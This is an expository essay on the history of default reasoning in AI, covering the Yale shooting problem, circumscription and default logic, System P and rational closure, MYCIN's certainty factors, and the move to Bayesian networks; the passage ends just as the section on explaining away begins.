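By the mid-1980s logicians had studied default logic and circumscription in technical detail, and people who built AI programs cited both informally, but hardly anyone had checked whether the logics gave the right answers on a practical problem. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, computer scientists at Yale, tried them on the frame problem, which researchers had long expected nonmonotonic logic to solve. Their paper *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986) describes a story of three events for which the logics did not yield the obvious conclusion.

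### Load, wait, shoot

Someone loads a gun, waits a while, and then shoots a person with it. We expect the victim to die. Hanks and McDermott wrote the story in the situation calculus, the notation of McCarthy and Hayes, in which every event leads from one situation to the next. The story starts in situation S0. Loading leads to S1, waiting to S2 and shooting to S3. There are four axioms:

1. The victim is alive in S0.
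2. After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
3. If a shooting event happens while the gun is loaded, the victim is dead afterwards, and the event is abnormal with respect to the victim's being alive.
4. If a fact is true before an event, it is still true afterwards, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

The fourth axiom expresses the default that facts persist. Circumscription adds the assumption that there are no more abnormalities than the axioms require. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should still be loaded in S2. But two different courses of events satisfy the axioms with minimal abnormality.

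| | Intended course | Unintended course |
|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | shooting ends "alive" | waiting ends "loaded" |

In the second course, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait. Any course of events must contain at least one abnormality. If the gun is loaded when it is fired, axiom 3 makes the shooting abnormal. If it isn't, then "loaded" failed to persist through the wait, and axiom 4 makes the waiting abnormal. Each course in the table has exactly one abnormality, so no course can have fewer. Circumscription yields only what is true in both, so we can conclude that the victim is alive up to S2, but not whether the victim survives the shot.

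Choosing the course of events with the fewest abnormalities produces a tie here, and it would give the wrong answer in a slightly longer story. Suppose the victim is standing, and a shot from a loaded gun makes the victim fall as well as die. The intended course now has two abnormalities, and the unintended one still has one. Circumscription, which doesn't count abnormalities, would still keep both courses, because it discards one only if another's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own.

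Default logic has the same problem. Its default rule is "if it is consistent to believe that an event is normal with respect to a fact, conclude that it is". Suppose we guess that the wait was abnormal with respect to "loaded". The rule then doesn't apply to the wait and "loaded", but it still lets us conclude that the shooting was normal with respect to "alive". By axiom 3, the gun was therefore not loaded in S2. Since it was loaded in S1, the wait must have been abnormal, as we guessed. The guess therefore passes Reiter's test and gives an extension in which the victim survives.

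This surprised Hanks and McDermott, because theories with several extensions usually had rules that openly conflicted, like the ones about Quakers and Republicans. Here the only rule conflicts with itself, because assuming that one event was normal lets us deduce that another was not. They found the same two outcomes in a third logic, which McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle, and when they replaced the situation calculus with another way of representing time.

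### Preferring later abnormalities

Which course of events we get depends on the order in which we make our assumptions. If we start at S0 and assume at each step that everything is normal, the gun stays loaded, and the first exception we have to accept is the victim's death. If we start at S3 and work backward, we first assume that the shot did no harm, and the exception we have to accept is that the gun became unloaded. Yoav Shoham therefore proposed chronological minimization, which prefers the course of events in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The death would happen later than the unloading, so we conclude that the victim dies.

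Shoham built a new logic around this preference, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that the user could specify which abnormalities to minimize first. In Henry Kautz's version, from *The Logic of Persistence*, one course of events is better than another if both have the same changes up to some moment and the first has fewer changes at that moment. Kautz proved that the victim dies under this method, but he also gave a counterexample to it.

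Suppose I park my car in the morning and later find it gone. The method puts changes as late as possible, so it implies that the car disappeared just before I found it gone. But a thief could as easily have taken it five minutes after I parked. Preferring late changes works for the gun because causes come before their effects, so an assumption about the gun should take priority over one about the victim. With the car, we reason backward from an observation to its cause, and knowing that the cause came first doesn't show when the theft happened. Kautz concluded that reasoning about persistence needs a richer theory of causation.

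Hanks and McDermott had also noticed that if several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to think the gun is no longer loaded. How long a fact lasts depends on what kind of fact it is, and a general preference about timing can't supply that information.

### Minimizing causes

Lifschitz then tried minimizing causes instead of abnormal events, using axioms that McCarthy included as an appendix to *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). The axioms state that loading causes the gun to be loaded, and that shooting causes death if the gun is loaded. A fact changes only if an action that causes the change succeeds. Circumscription then assumes that there are no other causal laws.

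This removes the tie. In the earlier version, unloading the gun during the wait avoided a later abnormality, because the shot no longer killed anyone. Now the unloading would require a new law, "waiting causes the gun to be unloaded", and adding it wouldn't let us drop any other law, because the law that shots from loaded guns kill is on the list whether or not anyone dies in this story. The smallest set of laws is therefore just the stated laws, and under them the victim dies.

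The method requires someone to state the causal laws, and it has difficulty with indirect effects. For example, moving a box also moves everything inside it. We would rather derive this from the fact that the objects are in the box than write a law for each object.

### Listing every cause of change

In 1991 Reiter, the inventor of default logic, published a solution that doesn't use defaults at all. It combined earlier ideas of Edwin Pednault, Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert. For every fact that can change, we write one "successor state axiom" that lists everything that can make it true or false:

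- The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action is loading, or the gun was loaded before and the action is not unloading.
- The victim is alive after an action if and only if the victim was alive before and the action is not a shot from a loaded gun.

Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so the gun is loaded in S2 if and only if it was loaded in S1, which it was. Firing the loaded gun then leads to S3, so the victim is not alive in S3. This is an ordinary deduction, and no second outcome is possible.

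Reiter's approach also needs far fewer axioms, since a program with 1,000 changeable facts needs only 1,000 successor state axioms instead of up to 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Reiter's axioms solve this representational problem, but Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes it from an inferential problem that they leave open. To work out the state of the world after ten actions, a program still has to infer, for each fact and each action, whether the action changed the fact. Thielscher's alternative describes an action by the difference it makes to the whole state, so the program can carry over all other facts unchanged.

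The deduction in Reiter's solution is monotonic because whoever wrote the axioms has already made the defeasible step. By writing "if and only if", they assumed that a gun can become unloaded only in the ways the axiom lists. If we find out that the gun's magazine sometimes falls out, we can't add this as a new premise, because it would contradict the axiom. A person has to rewrite the axiom, whereas in default logic the program would withdraw the conclusion itself.

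Brachman and Levesque list what this version of the situation calculus leaves out, including simultaneous actions, actions that take time, and hidden actions by others. The theft in Kautz's example is a hidden action. Successor state axioms therefore solve the shooting problem for a program that knows every action in the story, such as one that plans its own movements in a closed warehouse, but we can't use them to decide whether a car is still where we left it in a public parking lot.

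### McDermott's critique

McDermott drew a much wider conclusion from the shooting problem. In *A Critique of Pure Reason*, published in *Computational Intelligence* in 1987 with a set of replies, he attacked what he called the logicist position. Logicists held that programs need a great deal of knowledge, that we should write it down as logical axioms before writing the programs, and that the programs would then do much of their reasoning by deduction. Reichgelt (1987) counts McCarthy, Patrick Hayes, Robert Moore and McDermott himself among those who had held this position.

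McDermott's main objection was that "very few interesting inferences are deductions." If we find an empty soda cup, we infer that someone drank from it, but the cup doesn't entail this. People also rarely prove that their plans will work. If most everyday reasoning is like this, axioms plus deduction will leave out most of what a program needs. One possible defense was to add a second theory that specifies how to use the axioms. McDermott answered that this theory would have to be so powerful that writing it would amount to ordinary programming.

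Nonmonotonic logic was another defense, because it was supposed to extend deduction to cover such cases. Hanks and McDermott had already objected to how researchers were repairing it. Circumscription had appealed to researchers because one simple rule, the same for every subject, would produce the right conclusions. After the shooting problem, they first decided that the victim should die and then looked for a complicated formula that gave this answer. Hanks and McDermott thought that the real theory was the reason for preferring one outcome, for example that causes come before effects, and that translating it into a circumscription formula added little. The translation might have been worth doing if the formula led to conclusions that nobody had foreseen, but in a large theory it was very hard to work out what followed from the formula at all.

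This is a fair description of the first repairs, but fitting a rule to a clear case is not a fault in itself. Carnap's first requirement for a good explication was that it agree with most of our existing judgments. The important test is whether the rule also works on cases its designers did not have in mind. Chronological minimization failed that test on the stolen car, and the causal theories explained why chronological minimization had worked for the gun.

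### The replies

McCarthy's unpublished *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), from his files, mentions that a few months after the shooting problem appeared, his group had already found two formalisms that solve it. He expected McDermott to come up with harder cases and the logicists to keep solving them. He agreed that inferring a cause from an empty cup takes more than deduction, but thought deduction was an essential part of it. The only way to beat the logicists, he wrote, was to find a much better method that "isn't just logic in disguise", and he bet that anyone who tried would end up reintroducing most of logic.

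Another draft in the same files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), argues that McDermott should have asked which inferences we can usefully carry out by deduction, not which ones people make that way. Someone who has never studied geometry can see, without deducing it, that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but since Euclid the same inference can be made by deduction. Turning other parts of the world into mathematics always took years of slow work, and according to the draft, common sense should be no different. This is a good answer to the claim that the project was impossible, but it leaves open whether the work would take twenty years or five hundred.

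Other critics thought that McDermott had not conceded enough, or that he regretted his conclusion too much. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compare him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes that someone will find a flaw in the reasoning. They argue that logic is useful for showing that a line of reasoning is sound, but provides no way to come up with candidate solutions or decide which is best. They also reject the plan of writing the knowledge down first, because in their experience with expert systems, people discovered what knowledge was missing only by running an incomplete program and comparing it with an expert.

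Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with most of the critique but thought McDermott was giving up too much. Doyle regarded reasoning as an activity in which the reasoner has to choose which inferences to make, because any set of beliefs implies endless conclusions, nearly all of them useless. The choice depends on what the reasoner wants as well as what it believes. On this view, a default rule is a preference for making a certain assumption. Doyle still wanted to specify a program's knowledge before building it, but he thought the specification would have to include preferences and plans.

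The argument continued for several years. Nils Nilsson, a prominent logicist, defended explicit statements because a machine can use them for purposes its designer didn't foresee. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, agrees that this is valuable and credits the logicists with drawing attention to what people know rather than how programs search. But he points out that in standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. People learn from fallible perception and other people's mistakes, so their beliefs almost certainly contradict each other somewhere, yet they don't believe everything. By the logicists' own theory of meaning, a single pair of inconsistent axioms makes a large knowledge base meaningless.

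Researchers now have several good solutions to the shooting problem, and the frame problem that McCarthy and Hayes posed is largely solved for known actions with definite effects. Formalizing common sense in general has proved much harder, and few people still try to write it down as axioms and derive conclusions with a general rule of default reasoning. A contributor to ETAI's *Reasoning about Actions and Change*, an online discussion among specialists, referred to the "miserable state of research in nonmonotonic reasoning and action".

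### Common sense without axioms

The largest attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its staff entered statements by hand, mostly facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that people who have died stay dead. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of statements. It treats most of them as defaults and compares the arguments for and against a conclusion when they conflict. It also divides its knowledge into contexts and requires consistency only within each one, which partly answers Birnbaum's objection. Cyc found some commercial users, but it never came to learn most new knowledge by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would.

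Language models learned much of this knowledge without anyone writing axioms. They are neural networks trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text, which includes many cases of people drawing ordinary conclusions and then retracting them. If we describe the Yale shooting in English, a current model will answer that the victim probably dies, and will change its answer if we add that someone emptied the gun during the wait. This example is weak evidence because the puzzle and its solution have been in print for decades, but models do the same with unpublished stories.

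Early tests showed how quickly this ability developed and where it was unreliable. In 2020 Rachel Rudinger and colleagues gave models a description and a plausible conclusion, and asked them to write a sentence that would make the conclusion more or less likely. The best models, which had trained on examples of the task, succeeded 68 percent of the time. In 2024 Alina Leidinger, Robert van Rooij and Ekaterina Shutova tested seven language models on generalizations like "birds fly". The models handled exceptions such as penguins much as people do. But they sometimes changed their answers about whether birds fly after reading that owls fly, which supports the generalization, or that lions have manes, which is irrelevant. In default logic, the fact about lions would not affect the conclusion, because it is unconnected to the rules about birds. The models in both tests are now far out of date,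 so the results are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

McCarthy challenged the critics to find a different method. Language models are that method, and they work far better than any set of axioms for everyday questions. But McCarthy also wanted knowledge in a form that people could read and correct. We can point to the line in Reiter's axioms that implies the gun is still loaded, whereas for a language model we have only the weights and the answer.

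## What rules should defeasible inference obey, and can probability justify them?

Default logic and circumscription each began with a mechanism, and people found out what it implied by trying examples such as the Yale shooting problem. In 1985 the logician Dov Gabbay suggested deciding what conditions any logic of defeasible reasoning should meet before looking for a mechanism. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor developed this idea in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990). They observed that researchers had nearly always described nonmonotonic reasoning by the property it lacks, monotonicity, and they looked for properties it should have. ARC's 2022 list of coherence properties for a heuristic estimator follows the same method.

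Kraus and colleagues write A |~ B for "if A, normally B". It means someone whose information about a case is A would be willing to conclude B. A knowledge base is a set of such statements, and the problem is to determine which other statements of this form follow from it.

This notation distinguishes two claims that circumscription conflates. "Penguins normally fly" is false, but "Normally, a bird either flies or is not a penguin" is true, because most birds fly and few are penguins. In circumscription, both claims become logically equivalent formulas about birds that are not abnormal, so the user has to set priorities to distinguish them.

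### Six rules

Kraus and colleagues settled on six rules, which they called System P:

- **Reflexivity:** A |~ A. We may conclude what we already know.
- **Left Logical Equivalence:** if A and B are logically equivalent and A |~ C, then B |~ C. Rewording the information doesn't change the conclusions.
- **Right Weakening:** if A |~ B and B entails C, then A |~ C. We may conclude whatever our conclusions entail.
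- **And:** if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A |~ (B and C). We may combine conclusions.
- **Or:** if A |~ C and B |~ C, then (A or B) |~ C. If we would expect a good party if John came, and also if Cathy came, we should expect one on hearing that at least one of them is coming.
- **Cautious Monotonicity:** if A |~ B and A |~ C, then (A and B) |~ C. Learning something that we already expected doesn't cancel our other conclusions.

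Under Cautious Monotonicity, learning something we already expected should not make us withdraw our other conclusions. If we expect rain tonight and expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow, we should still expect Fireball to win after it rains. This principle seems hard to deny, but David Makinson showed that default logic can violate it, even with normal defaults. Suppose one rule lets us presume that Ann is at a party, and a second lets us presume that she is not there if we believe that Ann or Bob is. With no other information, only the first rule can apply initially, so we conclude that Ann is there, and therefore that Ann or Bob is. If someone then tells us that Ann or Bob is there, we learn only what we had already concluded, but the second rule can now apply before the first. This produces an extension in which Ann is absent, so a skeptical reasoner has to withdraw the conclusion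 that she is there.

Defeasible inference can't keep every rule of deduction. If we could chain defaults freely, "penguins are normally birds" and "birds normally fly" would give "penguins normally fly". We also can't allow contraposition, which takes us from "if A, normally B" to "if not B, normally not A". It would turn "birds normally fly" into "things that don't fly are normally not birds". Right Weakening would then give "things that don't fly are normally not penguins", and contraposing again would give "penguins normally fly".

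### Ordering situations by normality

The rules also have an interpretation in terms of possible situations. A preferential model consists of a set of states, each of which makes every statement in the language true or false, and an ordering that makes some states more normal than others, though some pairs may be incomparable. A |~ B holds in the model if B is true in all the most normal states in which A is true. A condition called smoothness requires every state in which A is true to be either one of these most normal states or less normal than one of them. This ensures that there are most normal states for A if any state makes A true. Yoav Shoham had proposed models of this kind with stricter requirements.

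In their representation theorem, Kraus and colleagues proved that a set of statements of the form A |~ B obeys all six rules if and only if it consists of exactly the statements that hold in some preferential model. We can therefore derive a statement from a knowledge base by the rules if and only if it holds in every preferential model of that knowledge base. If no derivation exists, some ordering of situations makes all the defaults in the knowledge base true and the proposed conclusion false.

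Suppose we have three defaults: penguins are normally birds, penguins normally don't fly, and birds normally fly. Cautious Monotonicity lets us infer from the first two that if something is a penguin and a bird, it normally doesn't fly. This preference for the more specific information follows from the rules themselves, whereas default logic lacks it. We can also derive that birds are normally not penguins. In the Nixon diamond, System P doesn't let us derive either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he wasn't, and there are no competing extensions to choose between.

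System P is also easier to compute with than default logic. Lehmann and Magidor proved in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992) that deciding whether a statement follows in System P is as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is a logical truth, which is one level below default logic in the polynomial hierarchy.

### Probabilities close to 1

The philosopher Ernest Adams had arrived at the same rules from probability, in work on "if" sentences from the 1960s and 1970s. Adams took "if A, normally B" to mean that P(B | A) is high. An inference is valid if we can make its conclusion as probable as we like by making its premises probable enough. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that if every premise has a conditional probability of at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has a conditional probability of at least 1 − ε. For any finite set of premises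 that can all be highly probable together, System P allows exactly the inferences that pass this test.

Adams also put a limit on how much probability a valid inference can lose. If we call 1 − P(B | A) the improbability of "if A, normally B", the improbability of a valid conclusion is never greater than the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. In the And rule, for example, "B and C" is false only when B or C is false, so its improbability given A is at most the improbability of B plus that of C. Two premises with probability 0.99 therefore give a conclusion with probability at least 0.98.

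The penguin example shows how defaults that seem to conflict can all be highly probable. Suppose all penguins are birds, 99 percent of penguins don't fly, and 99 percent of birds do. Only 1 percent of birds don't fly, including nearly all penguins, so penguins can make up at most about 1 percent of birds. This is why we can derive in System P that birds are normally not penguins.

Researchers who started from rankings of how surprising a situation is, or from degrees of possibility, arrived at the same core rules. This agreement is good evidence that the rules are not an artifact of one formalism.

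### The lottery paradox

In practice we would more likely choose a threshold, such as 0.9, and accept every conclusion at least that probable. This breaks both the And rule and Cautious Monotonicity. Suppose that of 100 flights, 10 arrive late, 10 lose a passenger's luggage, and none does both. A flight is on time with probability 0.9 and loses no luggage with probability 0.9, but the probability of both is only 0.8, so the And rule fails. Cautious Monotonicity fails because, of the 90 flights that arrive on time, 80 lose no luggage, and 80/90 is about 0.89, which is below the threshold.

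In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, this failure leads to a contradiction. A lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so with a threshold of 0.99 we accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. By the And rule, we then accept that every ticket will lose, but we know that one will win.

Kyburg gave up the And rule, so we may accept that each ticket will lose without accepting that they all will. But then we can't freely combine other accepted conclusions either. Adams's semantics keeps the rule and excludes the premises. If exactly one ticket wins, the 1,000 probabilities of winning must add up to 1, so we can't make them all as close to zero as we like. The sum bound also gives a sensible answer. The 1,000 improbabilities of 0.001 add up to 1, so the bound allows the probability that every ticket loses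 to be 0.

Probability therefore justifies System P for short arguments from very reliable premises. If each default has exceptions in 1 percent of cases, the lower bound on the probability of a conclusion that depends on 100 of them is zero. This bound describes the worst case, in which the exceptions never coincide. If the exceptions are independent, all 100 defaults still hold together with probability only about 0.37. The bounds may still describe how people reason. Pfeifer and Kleiter (2005), in *Coherence and Nonmonotonicity in Human Reasoning*, worked out upper and lower bounds for ordinary probabilities and found relatively good agreement with people's inferences in experiments on three of the rules.

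### Red birds

The main weakness of System P is that it lets us conclude so little. From "birds normally fly" we can't derive "red birds normally fly". In some preferential models, the most normal birds all fly and none of them is red, while the most normal red birds don't fly. Probability doesn't rule this out either, since 99.9 percent of birds might fly while every red bird belongs to the other 0.1 percent. The same is true of small birds and of birds seen on a Tuesday. We always know something else about a particular bird, so System P almost never lets us apply the default to it.

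Lehmann and Magidor proposed a further rule, rational monotony: if A |~ C, and it is not the case that A |~ not-B, then (A and B) |~ C. Under this rule, we should give up a conclusion only when we learn something we had expected to be false. Adding the rule to System P restricts the models to ranked ones, in which every state has a level of normality, so we can compare any two states. Rational monotony also has a probabilistic justification. If we allow infinitesimals (numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number) and accept whatever has a probability infinitesimally close to 1, our conclusions always obey the rule.

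Robert Stalnaker objected to rational monotony with a case about three composers. We take Verdi to have been Italian, and Bizet and Satie to have been French. If we learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, we no longer know whether those two were Italian or French, but we still think that Satie was French. Then we learn that Verdi and Satie were also compatriots, which we had no reason to rule out. Rational monotony requires us to go on believing that Satie was French, and so to conclude that all three were. Stalnaker thought we should leave open the possibility that all three were Italian.

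Even if we accept rational monotony, it doesn't tell us that red birds fly. It says only that either red birds normally fly or birds are normally not red. Lehmann and Magidor proved that the statements true in every ranked model of a knowledge base are exactly those that System P already gave. To get more, we have to choose a particular ranked model. Their choice, called rational closure, treats every situation as being as normal as the defaults allow. For a finite knowledge base we can compute it in three steps:

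1. Read each default "if A, normally B" as the strict statement "if A, then B". If the strict statements together imply that A is never true, the default is exceptional.
2. Put the defaults that are not exceptional at level 0. Repeat the test on the remaining defaults to find level 1, and continue in the same way.
3. To find out what follows from some information, discard the defaults level by level, starting with level 0, until the information is consistent with the strict versions of those that remain. Then draw conclusions by ordinary deduction.

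In the penguin example, the strict statements imply that a penguin both flies and doesn't fly, so there can be no penguins. The two defaults about penguins are therefore exceptional and belong to level 1, while "birds fly" belongs to level 0. Being a red bird is consistent with all three defaults, so we keep them all and deduce that a red bird flies. For a penguin we have to discard level 0, and the remaining defaults imply that it doesn't fly. With n defaults, the procedure needs at most about n² consistency checks.

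Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, reached the same levels in 1990 by starting from Adams's probabilities. Pearl's System Z ranks each situation by the highest-level default it breaks. A conclusion follows if it is true in all the lowest-ranked situations that fit the information. For a finite, consistent set of defaults, System Z gives the same answers as rational closure.

### Penguins and their wings

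Suppose we add that birds normally have wings. This default also belongs to level 0, so when we ask about a penguin, we discard it together with "birds fly" and can no longer conclude that penguins have wings. In System Z, a penguin without wings breaks two defaults and a penguin with wings breaks only one, but these defaults are all at level 0, so both kinds of penguin have the same rank. Both methods therefore withdraw more than they should when we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

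Lehmann and Magidor knew about this and defended it with another example. Suppose most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. Under rational closure, we can't infer that he is blond. If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, we can add that as a default. But if we had used a method that treats short Swedes as blond by default, and then found that only half of them are, we couldn't correct the mistake by adding a default, since "short Swedes are normally not blond" would be false too. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the question open in a single case. As a general policy, however, it means restating nearly everything we know about birds for penguins, ostriches, and every other exceptional kind of bird, which produces a list similar to the one that gave rise to the frame problem.

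*Another perspective on Default Reasoning* (Lehmann, 1995) later separated two assumptions. The presumption of typicality treats an individual as a typical member of its class unless we have reason not to, so we conclude that a red bird flies. The second, which Lehmann called the presumption of independence, goes further by presuming that an individual atypical in one respect is still typical in others. Christiano and colleagues later used the same phrase for treating two quantities as unrelated. Rational closure makes only the presumption of typicality, so Lehmann proposed a stronger method, lexicographic closure. It counts the broken defaults at each level and compares the counts from the highest level down. A penguin without wings breaks two defaults at level 0 and a penguin with wings breaks one, so we conclude that penguins have wings.

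Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1990), reached a similar result by combining infinitesimal probabilities with maximum entropy. Each default that a situation violates multiplies its probability by a small factor. If the factor for "birds have wings" were 1/100, a penguin would be 100 times as likely to have wings as to lack them. In effect, maximum entropy assumes that whatever keeps penguins from flying doesn't affect whether they have wings.

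Such an assumption is usually right, but it comes from how we divide our knowledge into defaults, not from the content of those defaults or the rules of System P. Suppose we replace "birds normally fly" and "birds normally have wings" with the single default "birds normally fly and have wings". The two versions are equivalent by the And rule and Right Weakening, so System P gives the same conclusions from both. But lexicographic closure and maximum entropy treat flying and having wings as properties that can fail separately when we write two defaults, and not when we write one. A penguin that can't fly breaks the single default whether or not it has wings, so neither method still lets us conclude that penguins have wings. Lehmann acknowledged that lexicographic closure is sensitive to how people present the defaults.

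## Why did AI move from default rules to Bayesian networks?

A default rule has no measure of strength, so default logic treats a rule that is right 99 percent of the time the same as one that is right 60 percent of the time, unless someone adds priorities. Engineers who built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, had been attaching numbers to their rules since the mid-1970s. Rich (1983), in *Default Reasoning as Likelihood Reasoning*, argued that default reasoning was a case of reasoning with such numbers. The engineers' first numbers were not probabilities, and it took about ten years to work out what they meant.

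### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN, a program from Stanford, advised doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and infections of the blood. In one of its rules, if an organism is round, grows in chains and reacts in a certain way to a stain, it is a streptococcus, with a certainty factor of 0.7. Certainty factors run from −1 to 1 and measure how much the evidence should change our belief, not how strong the belief should be afterwards. If two rules with factors x and y bear on the same hypothesis, MYCIN combines them as follows:

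- If both are positive, the result is x + y(1 − x).
- If both are negative, the same formula applies to their sizes, and the result is negative.
- If their signs differ, the result is (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of the two sizes).

Factors of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.9, while 0.8 and −0.5 combine to 0.6. When one rule's conclusion is another rule's premise, MYCIN multiplies the belief in that premise by the second rule's factor, so a belief of 0.6 and a factor of 0.4 give 0.24.

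The third formula fixed a problem in how MYCIN combined conflicting evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, explains that the program originally subtracted the evidence against a hypothesis from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise a hypothesis's score to 0.999, and one opposing rule of strength 0.8 then reduced it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 that MYCIN required to act on a conclusion. The third formula gives about 0.99 for the same evidence.

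The program gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases, from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior people, and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing that one source was a computer. They judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 percent of the time, against an average of 55.5 percent for the five specialists and 30 percent for a medical student. MYCIN's rating was the highest of the ten, but ten cases are too few to establish that it was better than the best specialist, who scored 62.5 percent.

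This success depended little on the exact numbers. William Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran the same ten cases after rounding every certainty factor to 0, ±1/3, ±2/3 or ±1, and MYCIN still recommended the same treatment in nine of them. The rounding made little difference because many conclusions depended on a single rule and one drug often covers several organisms. The evaluation is therefore good evidence for MYCIN's medical knowledge but weak evidence for its way of combining uncertain beliefs.

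David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, from a 1985 workshop, examined the rules for combining factors. MYCIN's creators had defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative one as the share of the existing belief that it removes. Under these definitions, the order in which a doctor enters test results can change the final probability far more than it should. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 0.4, and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If we apply the positive one first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. In the other order, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

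Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and kept the properties that the creators had wanted, such as that the order of the evidence should not matter. Any probabilistic measure with these properties is a function of the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which compares how probable the evidence E is if the hypothesis H is true and if it is false. One such function gives MYCIN's formula for combining two rules. But the properties also require the pieces of evidence to be conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether H is true, learning one piece does not change the probability of another. If two laboratory reports describe the same sample and each has a certainty factor of 0.6, MYCIN combines them to 0.84, even though the second report may add no information.

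People who wrote rules for MYCIN made this assumption whenever two rules supported the same conclusion, usually without knowing it. Heckerman found that with three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses, the assumption can even imply that a new finding is equally probable under two of them and so can't help us choose between them. This severely restricts a program that has to identify an organism from a long list.

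### The case for probability

If certainty factors were probabilities with hidden assumptions, it seemed better to use probabilities and state the assumptions. The usual objection, which McCarthy and Hayes had raised in 1969, was that nobody knows the probabilities. A full distribution over n yes-or-no variables needs a probability for all but one of the 2^n combinations of values. For 30 symptoms and diseases, this is more than a billion numbers.

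Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) replied that the objection confuses probabilities with frequencies. If a probability had to be a proportion of past patients with exactly these symptoms, we would almost never have one. For Cheeseman, a probability measures how strongly someone should believe a statement given particular evidence. Where information is missing, we assume conditional independence, or more generally maximum entropy. If the resulting predictions fail, we have missed some relation, and we should add it and keep the method. This is very close to ARC's presumption of independence.

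Cheeseman also answered an argument that MYCIN's creators had given for abandoning probability. Their expert agreed that the three findings made streptococcus 0.7 probable, but would not accept that they were also evidence of strength 0.3 against it. If the probability of streptococcus was 0.01 before the findings, then they raised it to 0.7 and lowered the probability of "not streptococcus" from 0.99 to 0.3, which makes them strong evidence against "not streptococcus". The expert was right to object, but the objection applies only to confusing a probability with a change in probability.

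Cheeseman thought default logic's "all birds fly unless proved otherwise" should be "most birds fly", one piece of evidence to combine with the rest. This fits McDermott's complaint that few interesting inferences are deductions. Cheeseman's account of where the first probabilities come from is less convincing. He held that they stop depending on vocabulary once the possibilities are physically real. For a ship somewhere in the Atlantic, equal areas of sea should have equal probabilities. If we then hear by radio that the ship has moved to a particular latitude, but static hides which one, equal ranges of latitude should have equal probabilities instead. Both answers are sensible, but each relies on a person who understands ships and radios to choose how to describe the possibilities.

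Cheeseman also relied on the physicist Richard Cox's theorem that any numerical measure of plausibility meeting a few reasonable conditions must obey the laws of probability. Davis, in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, objects that such theorems show only that some probabilistic model exists, not that a useful one does. This was the weak point in the case for probability in 1985, and researchers answered it with a way to build models that people could write down and computers could use.

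### A graph instead of a billion numbers

Judea Pearl, who later devised System Z, wanted a computational model of how people combine information from many sources into one coherent interpretation (Pearl 1986). His book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) distinguished two kinds of system. Extensional systems, such as MYCIN, attach a number to each rule and compute the strength of a conclusion from the strengths of its parts. They are fast but can give senseless answers. Intensional systems attach probabilities to whole states of affairs, which makes the meaning of the probabilities clear but seems to require an enormous number of them. Pearl's solution relied on the fact that people who can't estimate a probability often know very well which things directly affect which.

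A Bayesian network records that knowledge as a graph. Darwiche (2010), in *Bayesian networks*, gives an example with six yes-or-no variables. A fire causes smoke, and either a fire or tampering can set off the alarm. The alarm causes people to leave the building, and their leaving causes someone to report it.

smoke ← fire → alarm ← tampering

alarm → leaving → report

Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes, which we call its parents. The graph adds an assumption: once we know a variable's parents, nothing else except its effects, direct or indirect, can tell us more about it. If we know whether the alarm went off, for example, learning about the fire doesn't change the probability that people leave. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per variable:

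P(F, T, S, A, L, R) = P(F) P(T) P(S | F) P(A | F, T) P(L | A) P(R | L).

The full distribution needs 63 numbers. The tables need only 12: one each for fire and tampering, two each for smoke, leaving and report, and four for the alarm. With 30 variables and no more than three parents each, the tables need at most 240 numbers, instead of the billion for the full distribution. A graph and its tables determine exactly one distribution, so there can't be two competing results like the two extensions of the Nixon diamond.

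We can also read further independencies from the graph with a test called d-separation. Two variables are independent, given what we know, if something blocks every path between them. There are two cases:

- Where the path runs through a variable in a chain (X → Z → Y) or from a common cause (X ← Z → Y), knowing Z blocks it.
- Where two arrows meet (X → Z ← Y), the path is blocked until we learn Z or one of its effects.

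Smoke and tampering are independent at first, because the arrows from fire and tampering meet at the alarm. They become dependent when the alarm goes off.

### Explaining away

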